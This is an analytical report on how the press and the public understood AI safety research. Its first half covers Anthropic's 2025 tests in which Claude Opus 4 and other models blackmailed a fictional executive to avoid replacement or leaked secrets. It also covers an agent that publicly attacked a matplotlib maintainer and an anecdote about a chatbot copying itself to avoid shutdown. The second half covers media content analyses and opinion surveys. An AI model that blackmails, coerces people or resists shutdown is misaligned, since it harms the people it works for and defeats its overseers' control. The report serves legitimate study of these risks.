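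Nolan's article still contains two errors about the numbers. It describes the May test and then gives the June rates as results from "the same test", so readers would think the 96% came from the May test. It also calls DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate, although eight other models scored the same or lower. Anthropic probably contributed to the second error, because the first chart in its post shows only five models, all at about 80% or above, with DeepSeek-R1 at the bottom. The chart with all 16 models comes much further down.

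People who saw only a headline learned the least. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reads like a report of a real crime. PC Gamer's full headline, which begins *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*, gives the 84% figure without describing the test set-up. It also says that an independent researcher found "it" more deceptive than any earlier model. That finding came from the evaluator Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the version it released.

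A headline can include the test's set-up. The education company DeepLearning.AI did this with *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. Zeff's (2025) headline, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, left out the conditions, but the article's first sentence mentions "controlled test scenarios". Quartz described even the supervisor as fictional.

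### A warning about agents

Peter Salib made the case in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the result should be taken as a warning. He argued that as AI systems become better at pursuing goals, they will by default use whatever strategies might succeed, including unethical or criminal ones. A goal, an obstacle and some compromising information are enough to lead a model to blackmail, even if it doesn't fear death or wish anyone harm.

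The June study supports this argument. Nobody instructed the models to blackmail, and they stopped when the researchers removed the threat and the conflict. Prompts tuned on Claude worked on most other companies' models. In a related scenario about leaking military blueprints, Claude Opus 4 leaked under all eight goals tested, though the rate ranged from 2% for a goal about ethical principles to 84% for one about individual autonomy. A plain prohibition, which a cautious employer would probably try first, left more than a third of the blackmail in place.

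An AI agent has since tried to coerce a real person outside the laboratory, though not by blackmail over a shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called MJ Rathbun that submitted code to matplotlib, an open-source software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind.

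The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, doubted press accounts of this incident. It asked whether people had told the agent to write the attack, and even whether the maintainer was part of an experiment. In its view, signs of machine autonomy disappear once researchers disclose their exact instructions. The blackmail study is a difficult case for that view because its instructions are public, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs of the replacement-only version, where the instructions gave it no goal.

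### An artefact of a staged scene

Others think the scene itself produced the behaviour. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, called the set-up almost theatrical, with emails "straight out of a corporate thriller". Anthropic had also conceded in its post that there might be a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must go off. The prompt placed the affair, the deadline and the threat side by side, and a program trained to continue text may have treated all three as parts of a plot to complete.

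The fullest scientific version of this criticism comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects began with great excitement. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and the recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was mostly a repeated demand for an orange.

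Summerfield and colleagues found the same weaknesses in work on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that attributes beliefs and desires to a model without enough evidence. They cite the blackmail test only briefly, as one example of apparent deception. They want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

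Parts of this criticism fit the system card better than the June study. The card gives one scenario and one rate. The June study has a control condition, 100 runs per model and published code, which is roughly what Terrace brought to research on apes. But the researchers searched for prompts that produced misbehaviour, and their post does not report how often the models blackmailed when an ethical way out was available, which would be a more useful number for an employer. They also describe models as having "calculated" that harm was the best course. They base this on the reasoning the models wrote down, which they admit may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

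Retellings tend to leave out the instructions the chatbot was given. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, told a London audience about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server and "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) compared his account with Apollo Research's transcripts of the test and found that a person had told the chatbot to care about its goal.

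Anthropic's best reply to the claim that the blackmail was an artefact of the test is an experiment in which it asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. Out of 500 runs, the model wrote that it was in real use in 107 and in a test in 324, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the "real" runs (about 59) but in only 6.5% of the "test" runs (about 21). If the model had blackmailed only because it thought it was being tested, one would expect a higher rate in the "test" runs. Anthropic concluded that its tests might even understate the danger.

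The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody assigned the model to one belief or the other. A model that goes along with the story may both write that the story is real and play the villain. The experiment is good evidence that the model wasn't performing for a test, but it can't rule out that the model was continuing a story.

### Publicity for the company

The best evidence that the researchers made the blackmail scenario alarming for publicity came from a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team. This person told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the remark in a blog post.

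The Internet Governance Project argues that people who stand to gain from worry about AI autonomy run most of these experiments, and that no front page would carry the finding that AI models are scaled-up computing systems under human management. It compares the researchers to doctoral students who must find a significant correlation or see their work wasted. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, since alarm about AI helps justify both its safety teams and its reputation for caution. When Axios asked about the test, Jan Leike, who leads the company's safety efforts, said it was becoming obvious that "this work is very needed".

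But an experiment designed to persuade can still produce a true result. Anthropic released its code, so anyone could rerun the scenarios or look for tricks. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, enjoyed finding a record of changes in the code that included the label "better murder prompt". A company that wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to publish that record, to state in the system card that the model preferred ethical means, or to publish a chart on which its own flagship tied for the worst score. The wider charge that AI companies use warnings about their products as advertising doesn't depend on this case.

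The three readings can all be true. Anthropic contrived the scenario, partly so that policymakers would remember it, and this raised the blackmail rates by an unknown amount. The study still established that safety training in mid-2025 did not reliably stop leading models from choosing serious harm when they had few other options. It did not establish how often they would face such situations in real work.

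### The sequel of May 2026

A year later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributed the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training had consisted of conversations with a user, so the model had not learned how to behave as an agent with tools. On this account, the model relied on its original training text in an unfamiliar situation, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters do in such stories. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that it had "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

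They had some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to the character of Claude. Further training on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on such stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave.

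This indirectly supports the theory about fiction. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but did not train a model without the bad ones, and good stories might help even if the bad ones didn't cause the problem. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

Their finding that training works better when it explains the reasons for good behaviour is better supported. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios, which lowered its average misbehaviour rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. They got a similar result from a much smaller set of conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice.

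Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the version for a general audience, reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on the test. According to the technical post, Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenes resembling the test, so their scores are little evidence of how they behave in other situations. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar settings far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are therefore more encouraging, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that even a misbehavior rate of 0% does not guarantee safety beyond their tests.

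Press coverage focused on the part about science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) is more definite in its headline than the research, but its text quotes the words "most likely". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) uses the word "fictional" three times in its first sentence, says that 96% is not a real-world rate, and expresses doubt that the explanation is complete. But it wrongly describes the remedy as stories in which AI characters face the same kind of dilemma and choose better, when the interesting result was that stories about other things helped.

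Palat's Gulf News article, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, merged the two tests of 2025. It combined the instruction about long-term consequences from the May test with the company and blackmail rate from the June test. It also reported that Anthropic claimed to have "fully removed" the behaviour, which is a stronger claim than a perfect score on one evaluation. The Jerusalem Post relied on The Next Web for part of its account, which put its readers one step further from the research.

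Some readers attributed the model's behavior to fiction long before Anthropic did. When Slashdot ran the story in 2025, commenters joked that nobody should let the model watch *2001*, *Ex Machina* or *Terminator*. One of them doubted that the source mattered, since a human blackmailer probably got the idea from somewhere too. That is a fair objection to anyone who finds the explanation reassuring, because a threat copied from a novel would do as much damage to its target as any other.

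Newer models still failed some tests of this kind. In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues reported other failures in simulations with models from several companies, including an agent that coached a fictional employee to leak confidential information. They cautioned that they had searched for failures, so the failure rates could not be used to rank the models. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) covered the leak in dramatic detail but told readers that nothing had happened at Anthropic and that no real employee had leaked anything.

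### The penalty on openness

Everyone who wrote about the blackmail test in May 2025 knew of it because Anthropic had chosen to publish it. Goldman wrote that publication led to a backlash on social media, where some people said the findings made them distrust both the model and the company. Much of the anger concerned a different test in the same system card, in which the model reported its user's wrongdoing to outsiders. Goldman thought other companies might respond to the backlash by disclosing less.

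Alarming headlines give companies an incentive not to publish blackmail test results, or not to run the tests at all. Suppose two companies have equally risky models, and only one looks for blackmail and publishes what it finds. Readers will see alarming headlines about that company and none about its rival, and may conclude that the rival's product is safer. A commenter on the forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* tried to correct for this by arguing that companies which neither admit the risks nor take reasonable steps against them are far worse.

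It is harder to show that the penalty has changed what companies do. Goldman pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both happened before the blackmail headlines, so the backlash can't have caused them. Anthropic itself published the larger study a month after the criticism. Before the launch, its product manager Michael Gerstenhaber had told Goldman that openness was meant to pressure other companies to be safer, in a "race to the top".

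The penalty may also depend on the audience. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Goldman quotes, said that the people who need this information are a small minority trying to keep track of the technology. Publishing the alarming result may have raised Anthropic's standing with them and with policymakers but put off customers.

A company can reduce the unfairness by testing competitors' models alongside its own. Anthropic did this in the June study, and Zeff's headline accordingly included the words "not just Claude". But Anthropic chose the scenarios and had tuned them on its own models, so it could have missed situations in which a rival's model would do worse.

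## Studies of how the press covers AI risk

The 2016 headlines about rules and kill switches and the 2025 headlines about blackmail show how individual stories go wrong, but they don't show what coverage readers usually see. To find that out, researchers use content analysis. They collect a large sample of articles, ask the same questions about each one, and count the answers. They might record whom the reporter quotes, for example, or whether the text mentions a danger. Even the largest samples cover only a small part of what the press publishes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) collected 293,729 articles on generative AI from mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025.

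### Company announcements as news

In 2018, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford University published *An Industry-Led Debate*, an early British study in which Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, including smartphones, running shoes and sex robots. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Reporters and commentators rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem in question.

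The study's figure for industry sources, 33%, has been reported in two ways. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that a third of the articles relied on such sources. Nielsen later wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that a third of the sources came from industry, which fits the study's abstract better. The two measures can differ a lot. If every article quoted one executive and two professors, a third of the sources would come from industry, but every article would include an industry source. In both versions, industry's share is nearly twice academia's.

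The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019) compared how often British and American news outlets mentioned AI scholars with how often other academics cited them. The 16% of scholars with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the citations. Per person, they received nearly ten times as many mentions as other scholars ((64.8 ÷ 16) ÷ (35.2 ÷ 84) ≈ 9.7), but only about 1.2 times as many citations. A few celebrities account for much of this difference. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund point out in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) that ten scholars took up 70% of the media space. A company that hires a famous professor therefore gains a spokesperson whom reporters already call.

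### Warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues studied how news coverage of AI changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They gathered 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before the launch and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India.

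A program then labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI with semantic frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, with roles for the people and things involved. This is narrower than framing, which is the choice of what a report stresses and leaves out. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, the word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, with the artists as the speaker and the use of the images as the topic.

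After the launch, the share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of that rise may only reflect longer discussions of AI, because the average number of mentions per article went up by a third, which gave each article more chances to include a word about danger. But danger-related frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, which longer discussions can't explain, and the Warning frame's share tripled.

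Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses such as fraud. The share about very broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Someone who reads about "AI risks" without further detail can't tell which harms the writer means. Wang found the same ambiguity in policy documents.

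Most of the increase in articles with a danger-related frame, however, came from the growth in coverage. The sample contains 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it. The number with a danger-related frame rose from about 50 a month to about 377, and would have reached about 317 even if their share had stayed the same. These volumes are approximate because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

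The study also can't separate ChatGPT's effect on coverage from the effects of other events. In March 2023, for example, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Reporters who covered the letter would have used more words of warning whatever their own views on AI.

Larger samples suggest that the press does not routinely write about AI as if it had a mind, despite headlines in which Claude "learned" something and "blackmailed" someone. Ryazanov and colleagues found AI in the role of a thinker or speaker in 3.22% of sentences before the launch of ChatGPT and 2.33% after it. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, an analysis of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, found that such language was present but not dominant, and varied more between outlets than between regions.

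### Which risks, and where

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared news coverage of AI in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa from January 2022 to October 2024. They could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they found because of paywalls and dead links, so their sample leans towards free news. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 12,385 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and then to sort those effects into seven categories.

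Social, economic and environmental harm was the most common category in South Africa (44.6% of these articles) and the United States (37.3%). Misuse by malicious actors was the most common in the other four countries. Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to technical safety research, appeared in about a fifth of the American and Israeli articles and less often elsewhere.

Allaham and colleagues also compared U.S. outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each kind of risk.

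| Risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The right-hand column rests on only about 460 articles. Articles in the same category also differ greatly in content. Under discrimination, left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour, while right-leaning outlets wrote about an image generator that portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Under system failures, examples from the left include ChatGPT's crude guardrails, and examples from the right include human extinction. Two readers could both learn from the news that AI is unsafe but fear almost entirely different things.

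*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, covers 27 countries over the same period. Of the 42,853 articles in the study, 16,312 reported a negative effect of AI. Of these, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 7.24% mentioned existential risks, which include extinction and loss of control. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). The small share of articles mentioning existential risks is hard to reconcile with the complaint Nielsen had heard from many computer scientists that the press is obsessed with killer robots.

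These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of the human coders. Its average F1 score was 0.60, on a scale where 1 means a classifier finds every true case and raises no false alarms. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the true cases. They dropped the category that contained system failures and safety problems, so the larger study doesn't measure how much attention those received.

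A country's news about AI may also be gloomy because its news in general is gloomy. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tested this with 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and the other 4,000 either mentioned it only in passing or were included by accident, such as articles about Air India. Piper and Pearman used two language models to assess each article's tone and identify its moral, the lesson a reader would take from it.

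North American articles about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were even likelier to be negative, at 40.8%. North American outlets were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to draw a cautionary moral about AI, but this gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for tone.

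That adjustment may remove too much. An article about a dangerous AI system is negative because of the danger, and the same models judged both the tone and the moral of each article. The comparison with other subjects is stronger evidence that North American outlets were not unusually negative about AI.

### Cautious in tone, dependent on industry

Researchers disagree about whether the press is too kind to AI. Nielsen reviewed the research in a 2024 article and concluded that coverage was mostly positive and led by industry. The article cites a review of 30 studies that found largely positive evaluations, and a Canadian report that found very few critical voices. Most of this work predates the boom in generative AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September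 2023. The study found the reporting more critical than earlier accounts had assumed.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Fehér and Nguyen, 2026) also found a cautious tone in 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. According to Corvinus University, the articles date from the year before generative AI's breakthrough, so this caution was not a reaction to ChatGPT. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Quoting a critic might not have made those stories less positive, since a short item about a product launch is likely to be upbeat and to quote only the company.

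A story's tone is a poor measure of its independence from AI companies. The blackmail stories of 2025 were alarming, but nearly everything in them came from Anthropic. Counting the people quoted is a more direct measure. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) did this for articles about AI in The New York Times from January to March 2024, and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat also observed that the newspaper called company insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", and that it tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics regardless of what they said. The study covers only one newspaper over three months, and business stories naturally quote businesspeople.

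No content analysis from 2025 or 2026 seems to have examined news about AI safety research itself. Such an analysis would count how often reporters quote an independent researcher, name the funder and state the limits of the research. The closest is probably *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026), which coded whom The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal quoted and whom they held responsible for ethical problems. It found that the newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. But it covered generative AI in general, so a story about a chatbot's effect on jobs would count as much as one about a safety test.

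It is therefore unknown how often readers of a story about safety research learn who paid for the work. To find out, a study would start from a list of papers and system cards, find the stories about each, and check whether the reporters mentioned the funder. It would also need to include papers that got no coverage, since the press may ignore research that no company publicizes.

### How companies write about safety

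There is more evidence about the material that companies give reporters. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents, mostly blog posts and opinion pieces, from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for words such as "safety", "harm" and "trust" and took 25 relevant results per company, completing the collection by July 2025. They used critical discourse analysis, which means reading closely to find how a text's wording supports its writers' power.

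De and colleagues found that the companies described safety as a responsibility they shared with users, governments and civil society, but were vague about accountability for harm that has already happened. Google told governments to be cautious about changing the rules on liability. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible. The companies also presented safety as a process that can't be finished before release, and Anthropic compared its evaluations to monitoring nuclear power and flight-testing aircraft.

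De and colleagues argue that such language makes the companies look like indispensable guardians of safety while limiting outside control. The comparison with aircraft could equally support stronger outside control, because regulators can ground an aircraft even if its manufacturer objects. The study also has no comparison group, and universities and governments may be just as vague about who pays for harm. A different team could also read the same passages more charitably.

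The study's 75 documents include no journalism, so it can't show that reporters repeat the companies' idea of safety. It does show what a reporter would learn by relying on company posts alone, as PhoneArena did in 2016 when it copied Google's list of research questions. To measure how often reporters do this, researchers would have to trace phrases from company documents into news stories.

### Why reporters rely on companies, and how they could do so less

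One reason is that newsrooms can't keep up with the stream of releases, and a story can suffer from being even a day late, as the journalism professor Marisa Porto explains in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. A company's blog post is available on the day of the release, with figures and quotations. Checking it takes time, and by the time reporters finish, editors have often moved on to the next release.

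Tight newsroom budgets make this worse. When the 2018 British study came out, Brennen pointed to cuts in specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. A general reporter may not know what to ask about a system card and may struggle to judge whether an outside critic is right. Reporters also depend on the company for access, because only it can describe a test of an unreleased model or arrange an interview with the people who ran it. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, says journalists also swarm around whatever fills their social media feeds.

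In 2023 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann and the reporter Ari Sen published a guide in the Columbia Journalism Review for journalists. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Kapoor worked, they advised reporters to resist hype, question the data and investigate companies' labour practices. The AI researcher Abeba Birhane told the three that reporters who only repeat a developer's account become a "PR machine" for the product.

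Questioning the data would have helped with Anthropic's 26% figure, which was based on grades from one of its own models. Porto advises reporters to return to a story later and find out whether the product worked. Warzel wants them to concentrate on what AI can do now, which is sound advice for product launches but suits safety research less well, because much of the field studies systems that don't exist yet.

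Newsrooms as a whole show little sign of having changed since the guide appeared. Barakat's count for The New York Times comes from the following year. In 2026, the journalism researcher Felix Simon told Straight Arrow that reporters still tended to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Some reporters do better, as Huo did in covering OpenAI's pilot scheme for outside evaluators for NPR, but nobody seems to have measured whether such stories have become more common.

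Defenders of the press reply that reporters have also exposed serious failures. Allaham and colleagues argue that journalists, unlike a company's own research team, are structurally independent and can uncover harms even when exposing them conflicts with corporate goals. They cite investigations of the Dutch child benefits scandal and of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems, are based on newspaper articles.

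The independence has limits, because companies such as Google and Meta influence which stories people see online, as Porto notes. The examples also partly answer the charge of dependence on AI companies. The Dutch scandal was mainly a government failure, although COMPAS was a commercial product. In both cases, reporters could find affected people outside any AI laboratory and examine what had happened. A laboratory test has no such witnesses, so a reporter who wanted to check the 84% blackmail rate in May 2025 would have had to rebuild the scenario from the description in Anthropic's system card.

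## Surveys of what people know about AI and whom they trust

Content analysis shows what the press publishes, but researchers need surveys to learn what readers take from it. Most recent surveys come from the United States, and pollsters ask about AI in general, or the companies that make it, far more often than about safety research.

### Knowledge and confidence

In July 2026, a team led by Rutgers University researchers asked 5,154 American adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Respondents got 48% right on average, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Yet 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. People who used AI every day scored 49% on average, though 82% of them said they understood the basics.

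Random guessing would give a score of about 50%, but people who know some facts and firmly believe some falsehoods can get the same score, so it doesn't show that the respondents were guessing. The comparison between groups is more informative than the score itself. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the survey report, concluded that using AI seems to build confidence much faster than knowledge. The figures fit that conclusion, but another possible explanation is that people who were already confident took up AI sooner.

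Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S.* reports that in the survey's first wave, in autumn 2024, people with higher incomes and more education knew more about AI and were more likely to trust it. The respondents came from an online panel, not a random sample, and the researchers used quotas and weights to make them resemble the population.

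One survey came closer to testing knowledge of safety research. In autumn 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette, working for the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 American adults which of 16 things AI could already do. The survey report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), says that many people knew AI can translate correctly and recommend films. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

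Much of the evidence for those last two abilities comes from constructed tests, so a respondent who had read Summerfield and colleagues' criticism might reasonably have hesitated over an answer the pollsters treated as settled.

Bryson Gillette also found that people with high scores worried more. Among high scorers, 79% thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because people who expect the worst of AI can get the items on deception and shutdown right without having read about either.

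### What people mean by "AI"

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, the kind of system Anthropic tested in its study of 16 models. A headline about an AI that blackmails an executive may therefore lead many readers to imagine a chatbot that became hostile.

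People's opinion of AI can also depend on what they take the word to mean. In 2025, the pollster Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, at 42% to 41%. Pew found that 50% were concerned about AI and only 10% were excited. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven tried to explain the difference by asking 500 American adults the Ipsos question and then having an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about when they answered.

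Most respondents had thought only about AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information. In this group, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of respondents had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance. Only 31% of them said the benefits were greater, and 39% disagreed.

Respondents described their thinking after they had answered, so some may have been justifying their answer instead of recalling how they reached it. Second Raven also promotes AI interviews as a better method than standard polls, so it has an interest in finding fault with the polls. Its overall result, 50% to 20%, was far from the near-tie that Ipsos found with the same question, so something other than the meaning of "AI" must also affect the answers.

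The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. A month earlier, Pew had asked people how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. But Pew also let people answer that the impact would be equally positive and negative, which 27% chose, or that they weren't sure, which 19% chose. Quinnipiac's 55% would make a more alarming headline, although both polls found more pessimists than optimists.

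### Do people think safety guidelines bind developers?

No published survey seems to have asked people what they think AI safety research is, or whether they think its guidelines bind developers. We therefore don't know how many people mistake a research agenda for a set of rules, as in the 2016 headline that called one "5 safety rules". A pollster could find out by describing a research agenda, a company's voluntary policy and a law, and asking which ones a developer has to obey.

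The survey questions closest to AI safety research are about control. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey that asked 1,099 American adults whether they trusted the creators of an AI to "control all current and future versions of the AI". Only 27% did, according to the Sentience Institute, the non-profit that ran the survey. The word "all" makes it hard to answer yes. Many safety researchers would also answer no, because controlling future systems is one of the problems they are trying to solve.

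The same respondents tended to agree that governments could effectively enforce rules on AI development, with an average of 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7. But when Bullock and colleagues asked how much they trusted governments as part of the system around AI, the average was only 3.09. Evidently, people can believe that a government is able to make developers follow rules but doubt that it will use that power well.

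Other polls suggest that few Americans believe a strict code already governs AI. In June and July 2026, 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Bryson Gillette's survey, half of respondents expected companies to develop "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled people across many tasks, with minimal safeguards. This evidence is only indirect, because someone could believe that researchers' guidelines are binding and still find them too weak or expect companies to break them.

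Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine whether and how to develop such AI. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies that develop AI, which came fourth. People with low knowledge scores, however, put the companies first. All respondents had first read a description of expert-level AI that mentioned critics' warnings of significant risks, which may have affected their answers.

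### Trust in AI companies

The largest of these surveys is Anthropic's own. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the findings as *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how people develop and use AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts got 43%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and state and local government 19%.

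With so many respondents, the national margin of sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points. But a large sample doesn't help if people understand a question differently, and Anthropic's report only paraphrases this one.

Other researchers have asked about different aspects of trust. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) analysed a survey of 2,000 Americans conducted in June 2018, four years before ChatGPT. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,690 American adults. The table compares the questions and shows the share of people who gave the answer most favourable to the companies.

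| Survey | What respondents judged | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Confidence in tech companies to develop AI in the public's best interests | 44% ("a great deal" or "a fair amount") |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Whether creators of large language models put safety over profits | 23% |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, June 2025 | Whether AI developers have the public's interests and safety in mind | 33% |
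| Anthropic, late 2025 | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use | 15% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% ("a great deal" or "quite a bit") |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Whether the rules that AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public | 9% |

The 44% in the first row and the 8% in the fifth are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that trust collapsed. Zhang and Dafoe offered "a fair amount" as the second of four levels of confidence, while Pew's respondents could choose "some", the third of five. A quarter of Pew's respondents chose "some", and counting them would raise its figure to 33%. Pew's question also covers any American company that uses AI, such as a bank, so it doesn't measure trust in the laboratories alone.

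Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly. Public doubt about the companies therefore hardly changed during a period that included the blackmail headlines. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% over the same period.

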